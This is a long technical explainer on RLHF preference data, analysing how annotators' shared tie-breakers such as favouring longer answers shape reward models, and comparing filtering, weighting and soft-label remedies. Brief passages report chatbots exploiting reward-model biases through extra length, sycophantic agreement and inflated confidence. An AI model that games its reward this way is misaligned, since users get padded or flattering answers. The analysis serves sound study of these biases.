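In the third row, winners are longer on average and length correlates with quality, but the weight on length is zero because the two terms in the formula cancel. The theorem allows this exception, since Moya and colleagues claim only that the weight is nonzero "generically", meaning outside a set of exact coincidences. The coincidence is less rare than that suggests, because for small margins it happens whenever labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with quality alone and the model can measure quality perfectly. A correlation between length and quality therefore isn't enough to mislead an ideal reward model. Length must help predict the winner *after* the model has taken quality into account, and a shared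 tie-breaker makes it do so.

A correlation between length and quality makes the effect of a length tie-breaker worse, as the fourth row shows. When the longer response is usually better, pairs with a clear winner provide less evidence against a bonus for length, so the reward model gives length some of the weight it would have given quality.

In the last row, the developer tries to fix the problem by discarding pairs that the longer response won, until longer responses win exactly half of the remaining pairs.

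Most of the discarded pairs would be ones where the longer response was better. Shorter, worse responses would then win too often among the remaining pairs, so the reward model would learn to penalise length.

### Why more data does not help

Collecting more pairs shrinks the chance imbalances left by coin flips but not the imbalance caused by a shared tie-breaker, so M_L stays at 0.12 however large the dataset is. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* makes the same distinction between independent deviations, which fade as labels accumulate, and systematic shifts, which can persist into the reward model and then the chatbot.

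Moya and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error. They split it into an estimation term, which shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which doesn't depend on the number of pairs. The shift term matters when the relationship between length and winning changes after training. If longer responses kept winning at the same rate, the weight on length would do no harm by this measure.

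One experiment tested the prediction on a small neural network whose inputs mixed features that determined quality with features that only correlated with it. When that correlation was reversed, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, and more training data of the original kind didn't fix this.

In another experiment, a language model learned to choose between hotels. A hotel's value depended only on price, distance and rating, but in the training data it also correlated with attributes such as lobby size and building age. The model chose correctly in 92.25% of comparisons when this correlation held, 74.00% when it was removed, and 64.20% when it was reversed.

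Neither experiment involved annotators breaking ties, but both show that a trained network can rely on a correlated feature even where an ideal model would ignore it, perhaps because the network measures quality imperfectly and uses the other feature to compensate.

### How optimisation turns a habit into a rule

Suppose a chatbot writes several equally good responses and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. Quality adds the same amount to every score, so the longest response is always selected, even though the length bonus of 0.37 is small next to the quality weight of 1.78. A bonus of 0.01 would have the same result. The annotators, by contrast, picked the shorter response in 30% of incomparable pairs.

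Reinforcement learning favors the long response less absolutely, because the penalty β limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. If a long and a short response are equally good and equally likely at the start, the long one's bonus of 0.37 raises its probability to 59% with a β of 1, and to 98% with a β of 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) similarly reports that, at a β of 0.1, a response that the reward model prefers with a probability above 0.7 ends up with a probability above 0.99.

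Length can also outweigh real differences in quality. If the length bonus keeps growing in proportion to length, a worse response can outscore a better one once it is longer by about 4.8 times the length gap in the training pairs (1.78/0.37). A chatbot can learn to write such a response even if the training data contains none.

The scores of actual reward models also contain errors unrelated to length, which a small length bonus won't always outweigh. The bonus may also vary from one prompt to another. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a comparable case, in which some responses agree with a user's mistake and others correct it. A reward model can learn to favour agreement only from pairs containing one of each, just as it can learn to favour length only from pairs that differ in length. But even if annotators prefer agreement in most of those pairs, agreeing responses don't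 necessarily get a higher average reward. Under strong optimisation, the few highest-scoring responses matter more than the average.

### Early evidence on length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how a preference for length passes from labels to a reward model and then to a chatbot. The reward models were built on Llama-7B, which is old and small by current standards, and trained on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD's labels come from how the responses were generated, for instance by asking a model for an unhelpful answer.

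| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longer response wins in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average response before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average response after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, the chatbot's reward barely rose among responses of similar length. Nearly all of the improvement came from writing longer responses, even though the longer response had won only 55.7% of the training pairs.

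They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting chatbot to the original in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, against 58% for the chatbot trained with the real reward model. On RLCD, the figures were 64% and 63%. The AI annotators may favour length, so these results don't prove that the reward models had learned nothing else.

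To find out where the preference came from, Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair's margin during training. Most margins stayed near zero, so the models never learned to predict most labels confidently. Their confident predictions usually favoured the longer response, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs in which the shorter response had won.

This would be expected if many pairs had no winner and length was the easiest pattern to find. But a weak model would also leave many margins near zero, even on pairs with a clear winner that a better model could rank.

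Balancing the data so that winners were no longer than losers had mixed results. The correlation between reward and length fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, and accuracy fell by about eight or nine points on both. The slight negative correlations fit the last row of the earlier table, though the WebGPT model's accuracy was only 52.6%, so its scores may have been mostly noise. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62, which a model with a single weight on length can't explain.

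### Length and style in current reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had an incorrect answer, a concise correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. A model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is concise or long.

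All five models failed this test. An older one, based on DeBERTa, did much better when the correct answer was long. Several newer models did worse in that case, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

The direction of the bias can depend on the test. Across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, scores from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, still rose with length. The rank correlation was 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. When Fein and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt in a general set, the correlation within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five models. Using these models to choose the best of 64 responses is therefore very different from always choosing the longest.

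Style affects the scores too. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each response was of each of ten language models and correlated this with its reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but for every reward model, some language models' styles had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) looks at simpler features that a reward model could use in the same way as length, such as the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers.

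However, some new benchmarks can't detect whether a reward model uses length or formatting to break ties. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses a test set containing only pairs in which people decisively preferred the shorter response, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model could pass this test by giving length a small weight that never overrides quality, and still choose the longer response whenever quality is equal.

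### When a correction moves the bias

Length, lists and bold text often occur together, which makes it hard to remove a preference for just one of them. In the earlier example, where length had a weight of 0.12, suppose that exactly one response in each pair has a list, and that it is the longer one 90% of the time. If annotators break ties only by length, and the model's inputs include both features, the list gets no weight. If the developer removes length from the inputs and retrains the model, the list gets a weight of 0.10, because the labels still reflect the annotators' preference for longer responses and the list is now the best available indicator of which response is longer.

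*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a chatbot, a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a Skywork reward model's score minus a penalty for each token. As the penalty increased, the average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, and didn't change on multiple-choice questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A likely reason is that hedging takes extra words and reward models tend to score it lower.

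A correction can also work on average but fail on individual prompts. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that adjusts scores for length. When they pooled responses to all prompts, the method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up penalising length, three of them by more than the size of their original bias. The pooled figure was misleading because selection is between responses to the same prompt.

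One paper reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward model biases and found that none reported enough evidence to rule out the bias shifting to another feature. It recommends using the corrected reward model to select responses or train a model, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses. The paper's own experiment covers one chatbot and one reward model, so it shows that a length penalty can shift the bias but not how often this happens.

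### Are forced choices the cause?

None of these studies isolates forced choices as the cause of a preference for length or formatting. That would require randomly assigning annotators to label the same pairs with or without a tie option, training a reward model on each set of labels, and comparing how much weight the two models give to length.

*A Long Way to Go* shows that reward models can learn to favour length without forced choices. The preference labels in Stack come from upvotes, and those in RLCD come from how the responses were generated, so nobody had to pick a winner in either dataset. Reward models trained on these datasets still strongly favoured length.

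Longer responses may also be better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers wrote answers of varying quality to legal tasks and had annotators compare them. The better answers were usually longer, so the researchers rewrote some of the worse ones to be longer than the better ones and asked returning annotators to judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that about 66% of the annotators' original advantage over chance in picking the better answer was associated with length. They caution against calling all of this bias, because a good legal answer may need more words to cover exceptions and details.

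The base model also affects a reward model's biases. The three Skywork reward models in Fein and colleagues' study share a training pipeline but have different base models, and their biases differ. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question the model could otherwise judge correctly, the eight-billion-parameter version based on Qwen favoured the wrong answer 24% of the time, while the one based on Llama did so 31% of the time. Differences in the labels can't easily explain that gap.

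*RRM* (2024) comes somewhat closer to testing the role of the labels. It added pairs marked as neutral to the training data, and the resulting chatbots wrote shorter responses. But adding neutral pairs could weaken a preference for length regardless of its cause. The argument that forced choices contribute to length bias rests instead on the formula and on Slovic's choice experiments. It is unknown how much of the length bias in real reward models comes from tie-breaking.

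## Filtering pairs by annotator agreement

Agreement filtering removes pairs from the training data when annotators disagree about which response is better. The developer collects several labels for each pair and keeps only the pairs that meet a threshold, such as all three annotators choosing the same response. Annotators must still choose a winner for every pair, so filtering removes incomparable pairs only if annotators disagree about them.

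Filtering by annotator agreement will probably remove incomparable pairs if annotators choose between the responses at random. But if they share a tie-breaker, they will agree on incomparable pairs too, and many of those pairs will pass the filter.

### What a unanimity rule does to the example dataset

Take the earlier example, in which 30% of the pairs are incomparable. In the other 70%, each annotator picks the better response 85% of the time, and length is unrelated to quality. Three annotators now label every pair independently, and the developer keeps only the unanimous pairs. On a decisive pair, all three agree with probability

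0.85³ + 0.15³ = 0.6175

When three annotators each flip a coin to judge an incomparable pair, the probability that they all agree is 0.5³ + 0.5³ = 0.25. The filter therefore keeps 51% of the dataset, and the incomparable share falls from 30% to 15%. The longer response wins half of the remaining incomparable pairs, so the reward model still gives length no weight.

If each annotator instead picks the longer response 70% of the time, all three agree on 37% of incomparable pairs. Filtering then reduces the share of incomparable pairs only to 20%, and the longer response wins 93% of those that remain.

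| Rule | Choice on incomparable pairs | Pairs kept | Incomparable share of kept pairs | Longer response wins these | Labels bought per kept pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One label, no filter | Coin flip | 100% | 30% | 50% | 1 |
| One label, no filter | Longer, 70% of the time | 100% | 30% | 70% | 1 |
| Three labels, unanimous | Coin flip | 51% | 15% | 50% | 5.9 |
| Three labels, unanimous | Longer, 70% of the time | 54% | 20% | 93% | 5.5 |
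| Five labels, unanimous | Coin flip | 33% | 6% | 50% | 15.2 |
| Five labels, unanimous | Longer, 70% of the time | 36% | 14% | 99% | 13.8 |

With a stronger habit, the filter can increase the share of incomparable pairs. If annotators pick the longer response in 85% of these pairs, they agree on them as often as on decisive pairs, and the incomparable share stays at 30%. If they always pick the longer response, the filter keeps every incomparable pair but removes 38% of the decisive ones, so the share rises to 41%.

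Under the small-margin formula for feature weights, the three-label filter raises the ratio of the length weight to the quality weight only slightly, from 0.17 to 0.18. The filter leaves fewer incomparable pairs, but their labels are more lopsided, and the two effects nearly cancel.

The formula is inaccurate here, though, because requiring unanimity makes the margins large. If one annotator picks a response with probability p, the odds that it wins a unanimous vote of three are p³/(1 − p)³, so the fitted margin is three times the original. Exact minimisation of the Bradley-Terry loss gives a length weight of 2.27 and a quality weight of 6.78, compared with 0.37 and 1.78 before filtering. The ratio of length weight to quality weight rises from 0.21 to 0.33.

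The ratio rises because the decisive pairs no longer limit the length bonus. Before filtering, a large bonus would have made the model's predictions on those pairs noticeably worse. After filtering, quality separates the scores in those pairs so widely that the bonus hardly affects the predictions, and it can grow to fit the incomparable pairs. Shrinking all the scores again wouldn't lower the ratio.

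### How NVIDIA and Meta filter their pairs

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) filtered NVIDIA's helpfulness ratings in several stages. Three annotators rated each response on a five-point scale. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated it, for an average of 3.41 annotators per response. *HelpSteer2* kept the three annotations that agreed most. The contractor, Scale AI, also removed annotations from people whom it didn't trust or who consistently disagreed with others. Finally, *HelpSteer2* dropped a pair if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either response still differed by more than two points.

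This last step removed about 10% of the samples and left 10,681 pairs. Overall, the contractor and the researchers excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues describe the two-point threshold as a compromise, since annotators can disagree out of taste as well as misunderstanding.

Agreement on helpfulness, measured by a weighted version of Cohen's κ, rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.791 in the final dataset. Clearer instructions probably account for some of this, but filtering out disagreement raises κ regardless of what the labels measure. If annotators labeled every pair by flipping a coin and the developer kept only the pairs with unanimous votes, κ would be 1.

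Removing annotators who often disagree with the majority carries a similar risk. Suppose 70% of a pool always break ties in favour of the longer response and 30% always favour the shorter one. If the contractor removes the 30%, the longer response wins all of the labels on incomparable pairs instead of 70% of them.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA's later set of direct comparisons, Wang and colleagues dropped 10% of tasks because the three closest labels were more than two points apart and another 22% because the labels' average rounded to 0. That left 7,118 pairs, or about 70%. Because the scale had no zero, a pair with three retained labels survived only if all three favored the same response. Two labels with opposite signs can be within two points of each other only if they are −1 and 1, and the average of any three labels that mix those two rounds to 0. Any labels already set aside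 may still have favored the other response.

If two responses were tied in every other respect, the guidelines told annotators to pick the shorter one and mark it as slightly better. When three annotators follow this rule on an equal pair, they all choose the shorter response, and the filter keeps the pair. NVIDIA wanted this preference, so the filter did no harm here, but it would also have kept a preference for longer responses if the annotators had shared one.

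Annotators' written reasons could reveal some of these forced choices. In 7.6% of the justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference, the annotator doesn't state which response is better. Wang and colleagues found that some of these annotators described the responses as equal, even though they had to pick a winner. A developer could discard such labels even when they agree with other annotators' labels.

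Meta's filter for Llama 3 used the strength of the preference instead. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote Meta's account of its DPO training, which used pairs whose winner was labelled "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs with similar responses. This filter needs only one label per pair. It also works better than an agreement filter when annotators share a tie-breaker, provided that those who can't find a winner record only a slight preference. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, dropping every pair labelled "slightly better" would remove the pairs that annotators had decided by brevity. The filter would fail with annotators who have learned to give strong judgements, as Scale AI's may have.

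### When a model's agreement replaces people's

Collecting several human labels per pair is too expensive for a dataset of tens of millions of pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and trained their main reward models on a curated 26 million. They began with about a million pairs. Over eight rounds, people verified some of these using search engines and other tools, and AI judges labelled the rest using similar human-verified pairs as examples.

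Models alone checked the remaining tens of millions of pairs. A pair needed no new label if the best reward model so far gave the recorded winner more than a 50% chance of being preferred. Otherwise, AI judges relabeled it. The researchers also trained a "gold" reward model only on human-verified pairs. They kept pairs whose original label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the best reward model.

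A 50% threshold doesn't screen out close pairs, because any positive margin passes. It can also introduce a preference that was never in the human labels. Suppose annotators in the example dataset flip coins on incomparable pairs, and the developer keeps only labels that match a reward model's choice. If this model always recognises the better response but has a tiny length bonus, the filter keeps 85% of decisive pairs and half of the incomparable ones. The longer response wins every incomparable pair that remains. By the small-margin formula, this raises the length weight from zero to a fifth of the quality weight.

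This example is hypothetical, and the finished Skywork models don't show an obvious bias toward style. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick the better response despite differences in style, the eight-billion-parameter Llama version scored 86.5%, up from 49.3% for its predecessor on the same base. But RM-Bench uses pairs with a right winner, so it doesn't test how a model handles pairs without one.

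On the "Ties" subset of RewardBench 2, where several answers are equally right, the new model scored 81.2, about 7 points more than an earlier Skywork model on the same base, which scored 74.1. On factuality and mathematics, the gain was about 15 points. Better data appears to have helped with ties, but only about half as much as it helped with identifying the best answer.

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe Selective DPO, a method that uses a model's errors to choose which pairs to keep. They split a dataset in half at random, trained a chatbot with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the pairs in the other half. They did this three times, which gave them six models and three losses for each pair. They then averaged each pair's losses and kept the pairs with the lowest averages, whose labels could be predicted by a model trained on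 other pairs.

A pair that annotators settled by coin flip will usually look moderately or very difficult, because nothing in the other half of the data predicts its label. But if annotators share a tie-breaker, such as usually choosing the longer response, the models learn it. Incomparable pairs then get a low loss when the longer response won and a high loss when the shorter one won, and the filter removes the high-loss pairs.

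### Does filtering improve training?

Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4. The table compares chatbots trained on that half with ones trained by ordinary DPO. It shows their win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that also reports win rates adjusted for response length.

| | DPO | Selective DPO, easiest half |
| --- | --- | --- |
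| Mistral-7B, win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, adjusted for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |

These improvements are large, but the DPO scores came from another team's paper, so the two methods may not have been tuned equally carefully. Adjusting for length removes about 30% of each model's gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses, which they attribute to a possible bias in the data. One would expect this tendency from a filter that keeps predictable tie-breaking.

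They argue that the difficult pairs are too hard for the model rather than mislabelled. As evidence, they flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller, cleaner dataset, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. But random labels would give the same result, because they are still random after being flipped. A comparison of model sizes supports their explanation better. The best share of the data to train on was 64% for a three-billion-parameter model and 81% for one with 14 billion. If the labels on the extra pairs had all been random, the larger model would have had nothing to learn from them.

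Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on Skywork's discarded pairs and added these pairs to the training data, and the average score across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing labels chosen at random shouldn't help, so many of these pairs probably had a clearly better response but were mislabeled.

They also found that uncurated data added very little. In an early version of the dataset, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs didn't beat the starting model. In a smaller experiment, filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3 points over the starting model.

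Most of the benefit of human curation seems to have come from better-informed annotators. People who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting model's score from 71.0 to 71.4. With search engines, other tools and guidance on each pair, they raised it to 74.2. An annotator who can look up what the passport office does with a wrong payment may find that one answer is clearly better after all, so the developer can keep the pair.

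The experiment by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA comes closest to testing agreement filtering itself. A reward model trained on the filtered HelpSteer2-Preference data scored 93.7 on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7 when they put back the 10% of tasks with widely spread labels, and to 92.3 when they also used all the annotations for each task instead of the three most similar.

A one-point difference is weak evidence. The researchers picked the saved version of each model with the best RewardBench score, and removing just the 42 prompts they found to overlap with RewardBench lowered the score by 0.4. They also didn't restore the 22% of pairs whose ratings averaged out to 0, which are the most likely to include incomparable responses.

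Chen and colleagues added close pairs to the training data in translation and summarisation. For translation, a model produced 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst made a clear pair, while the two with the closest scores made a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one as its winner. For summarisation, they counted the pair with the smallest reward margin for each prompt as tied. In all three of their tasks, the best DPO models were trained on clear pairs alone. They still consider it wasteful to discard ties, and found that a loss function that treats a tie as a separate outcome could use them without the same damage.

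That result supports discarding close pairs if the alternative is to train on them as ordinary wins. It doesn't show what happens when people share a tie-breaker, because a metric chose the winners of the translation pairs. The translations in each pair were also close in quality on a single score, so the pairs are more like equal pairs than like the passport answers.

### What the developer gives up

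The first drawback of filtering is that it requires more labels for each pair kept. In the example with coin flips, 3,000 labels yield 3,000 pairs with one label each, about 500 pairs with three unanimous labels, or about 200 with five. NVIDIA's comparison doesn't show whether filtering is better than spending the same money on more prompts, because NVIDIA had already paid for several labels per pair.

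Requiring unanimity also removes hard decisive pairs much more often than easy ones. If 95% of annotators recognise the better response, three annotators will all agree 86% of the time. If only 60% recognise it, perhaps because the error is in a long calculation, all three will agree 28% of the time, and 23% of those unanimous votes will favour the worse response. The filter therefore leaves the least training data for the comparisons where the reward model would benefit most from it.

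Gao and colleagues saw this kind of drawback in mathematics. Their Mistral model, trained on 50% of the pairs, scored 14.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, while the ordinary DPO model scored 30.4. They attribute the lower score partly to excluding difficult examples, which often involve mathematics, and partly to correct answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs raised the score to 28.6.

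Losing disputed pairs is different because their labels record real preferences. If 80% of annotators firmly prefer A and 20% firmly prefer B, three annotators chosen at random will all agree 52% of the time. Keeping only the pairs on which they agree reduces the minority's share of the labels from 20% to less than 2%, and collecting more labels per pair would reduce it further.

Pairs on which annotators disagree are common, and Zhang and colleagues found that many of the disagreements arose from an unclear prompt or from differing views on whether and how to refuse a request. A developer may want a policy for these cases, such as asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, but a filter removes the examples that would show where the policy is needed.

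Removing close pairs also does not teach the reward model to score them equally. NVIDIA trained its Nemotron reward model on the filtered HelpSteer2-Preference data, yet in Zhang and colleagues' tests the model still gave widely different scores to responses that annotators agreed were tied.

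## Weighting or softening the loss by confidence

A developer can keep doubtful pairs but reduce their influence on the reward model, instead of filtering them out. A confidence weight does this by multiplying a pair's loss by a number such as 0.2. A soft label changes the target, so the model learns to give the recorded winner, for example, a 60% chance of winning instead of 100%. Only the soft label limits how large the margin between the two responses' scores can grow, though people often confuse the two methods.

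### The passport pair under a weight and a soft label

Suppose one annotator picked A and the developer suspects the choice was a coin flip. With a weight c between 0 and 1, the loss is −c log σ(m), and its gradient increases the margin m with strength cσ(−m). This is weaker than without the weight but never zero, so the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows without limit. With a weight of 0.2, the model still reaches any given margin but takes five times as long.

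A soft label t adds t times the loss for a win by A to 1 − t times the loss for a win by B, as Christiano and colleagues did for ties with t = 1/2. The push is then t − σ(m). It stops when σ(m) = t, which gives a best margin of

m = log(t / (1 − t))

For t = 0.6, that is 0.41. The table shows how strongly each version pushes the margin towards A. A negative number means training lowers the margin.

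| Current margin | Ordinary label for A | Weight of 0.2 | Soft label of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.05 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.35 |

The two remedies have the same effect when the margin is 0. But if the model already favours A by 3 points, weighting the loss barely changes that error, while softening the label corrects it strongly.

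A weight of 0 is the same as discarding the pair, so its margin depends on the other pairs. A soft label of 0.5 instead pulls the margin toward 0.

### Treating every label as slightly unreliable

Label smoothing sets the recorded winner's target probability to 1 − α for every pair, where α is the smoothing rate. A rate of 0.1 caps the margin at log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, which prevents the most extreme overconfidence but also affects decisive pairs. If 99% of annotators would choose a response, the correct margin is 4.6, but smoothing at 0.1 reduces it to 2.1. A single coin-flip label for A on the passport pair still trains the model to predict that A would win 90% of the time, the same target as if B were gibberish.

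The benefits of soft labels may come mostly from pairs that do have a winner. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on the 10% of Anthropic's pairs with the largest margins. The training loss quickly fell to almost 0 while the loss on new pairs rose, which they attribute to the model learning surface patterns. Soft labels kept the training loss from falling to almost 0 and improved performance considerably.

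Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, want to recover the margins that correct labels would have produced. They assume that each correct label has been swapped with a known probability ε. Write ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss with the recorded winner and ℓ₂ for the loss with the winner and loser exchanged. Label smoothing at rate ε uses (1 − ε)ℓ₁ + εℓ₂. Their correction subtracts the second term and rescales:

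[(1 − ε)ℓ₁ − εℓ₂] / (1 − 2ε)

This works because the terms for the wrong winner cancel when the numerator is averaged over whether the swap happened. The loss for the right winner is then multiplied by (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the loss on the correct label.

The correction needs far more data as ε approaches one half. Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that it needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as clean labels would, which is 25 times as much at a swap rate of 0.4 and 2,500 times at 0.49. The formula is undefined at 0.5, the swap rate of an annotator who flips a coin between the passport answers. In that case there is also no true label to recover.

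On a pair with one label, the correction also makes overconfidence worse. It adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the push to widen the margin, so at ε = 0.1 the push never falls below 0.125, however large the margin becomes. The errors average out only over many labels.

In one experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues swapped 40% of 10,000 preference labels, then trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier gave the continuations an average score of 0.78 with an ordinary reward model, 0.87 with label smoothing, and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. But the experiment used only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1, so every pair had one response that was better by that measure.

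They also tried Anthropic's data without adding swaps, so the true error rate was unknown. Of the four error rates they tried assuming, 0.1 worked best. The corrected version of DPO improved a Llama 2 chatbot's win rate by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and only 39.2% for label smoothing.

### Asking annotators how strong the preference is

Smoothing and the robust correction treat all labels alike. Meta used its annotators' ratings to separate strong preferences from weak ones, as *Llama 2* (2023) describes. Annotators marked the winner as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure, and the loss became

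−log σ(m − k)

where the offset k is larger for stronger ratings. An offset of 1 raises the push at a margin of 0 from 0.50 to 0.73, so the model learns to separate the two responses more widely.

This loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss when a label's offset is 0, and any positive offset pushes the two scores apart more strongly, so it doesn't soften doubtful labels. Whatever the preference strength, the loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. Meta reports that the offset improved its helpfulness model, especially on pairs that were easier to separate.

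Meta also measured how often its reward models agreed with the annotators at each preference strength. The table shows each model's agreement rates on its own kind of test data.

| Annotator's rating of the winner | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

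The last row is evidence about how annotators break ties. If Meta's annotators had usually settled close calls by picking the longer response, a model that had learned this habit should have predicted those choices well above chance. The model's accuracy was only about 55%. Most of these labels therefore look close to random, although annotators may have followed different rules, or a shared rule that the model failed to learn.

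A developer has to choose an offset for each rating, and one person's "slightly better" may be another's "better". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids fixed offsets by using data on which of two preferences is stronger, even when the two preferences concern different prompts. The loss requires the stronger preference to have at least as large a margin as the weaker one.

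Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, replaced the human rating with votes from a language model. They asked Llama 3 for ten judgements of each pair and set the offset to

k = |votes for A − 5| / 5

so that a unanimous vote gives 1 and an even split gives 0. They call this reward regularisation. To test it, three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The table shows how well the reward models' predictions correlated with those estimates.

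| Test pairs | Original reward model | With offsets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt has several correct answers (106) | 0.572 | 0.626 |
| Prompt has one correct answer (44) | 0.802 | 0.799 |
| Responses are paraphrases (26) | 0.631 | 0.652 |
| From datasets not used in training (50) | 0.377 | 0.488 |

The improvements are small for such small groups. They also downloaded the original model but trained the new one themselves, trying several learning rates, so the offset may not explain the whole difference. It would be surprising if it did, since the new loss is the same as the old one on an evenly split pair.

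Another weakness of the formula is that it ignores which response the language model preferred. If the human label is A and all ten votes go to B, k is still 1, and training pushes the reward model towards A harder than if there had been no votes.

### Where the confidence comes from

Besides ratings, developers can estimate confidence from whether annotators agree, how quickly they answer, or how large a margin other reward models assign. Random and shared tie-breaking affect these measures differently.

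| Source | Annotators flip a coin | Annotators share a tie-breaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator's own rating | Low, if annotators admit their doubt | Low, if annotators admit their doubt |
| Agreement between annotators | Usually low, but three agree a quarter of the time | High |
| Response time | Probably slow, if annotators deliberate first | Possibly fast, because a rule is quick to apply |
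| Average margin of several reward models | Near 0 | Large, in favour of the usual winner |

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, compared three of these sources on the MultiPref dataset. Their method doesn't convert confidence into a weight or a target. It only ranks comparisons by confidence, within groups where the ranking is meaningful, such as pairs labelled by the same annotator. If the winner's margin is m₁ in the more confident comparison and m₂ in the other, training maximises

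e^(m₁) / (e^(m₁) + e^(m₂) + 1) × e^(m₂) / (e^(m₂) + 1)

The first factor favours a larger margin for the more confident comparison. The second is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability for the less confident one. When both margins are 0, the more confident comparison receives a push of 0.67 and the less confident one 0.17, instead of 0.50 each. The model would therefore learn the passport pair more slowly if the developer ranked it below a decisive pair in confidence, but the margin that minimises the loss for the passport pair would still be infinite.

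Ranking by agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the ordinary loss, and matched it with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the annotator's stated strength added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because people rate their own preferences noisily, and because the method could use only comparisons with different ratings, of which there were few. Ranking by response time did poorly, although it had worked well in simulations where faster choices reflected stronger preferences. MultiPref's annotators also recorded ratings and reasons, which would have obscured any link between speed and strength of preference.

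Agreement looks like the best source of confidence estimates on this evidence, but the test is biased towards it. RewardBench 2 mostly measures whether a model identifies the better response, and agreement is a good sign that there is one. Kaufmann and colleagues also discarded ties, so the experiment provides little evidence about pairs in which neither response is better.

Vote shares can also serve as soft labels. A three-to-two vote gives a target of 0.6, but a unanimous vote, even from a small panel, gives a target of 1, which makes the best margin infinite again. Adding one imaginary vote for each response keeps the margin finite. A single label for A then gives a target of 0.67 and a best margin of 0.69, while three unanimous labels give 0.8 and 1.39.

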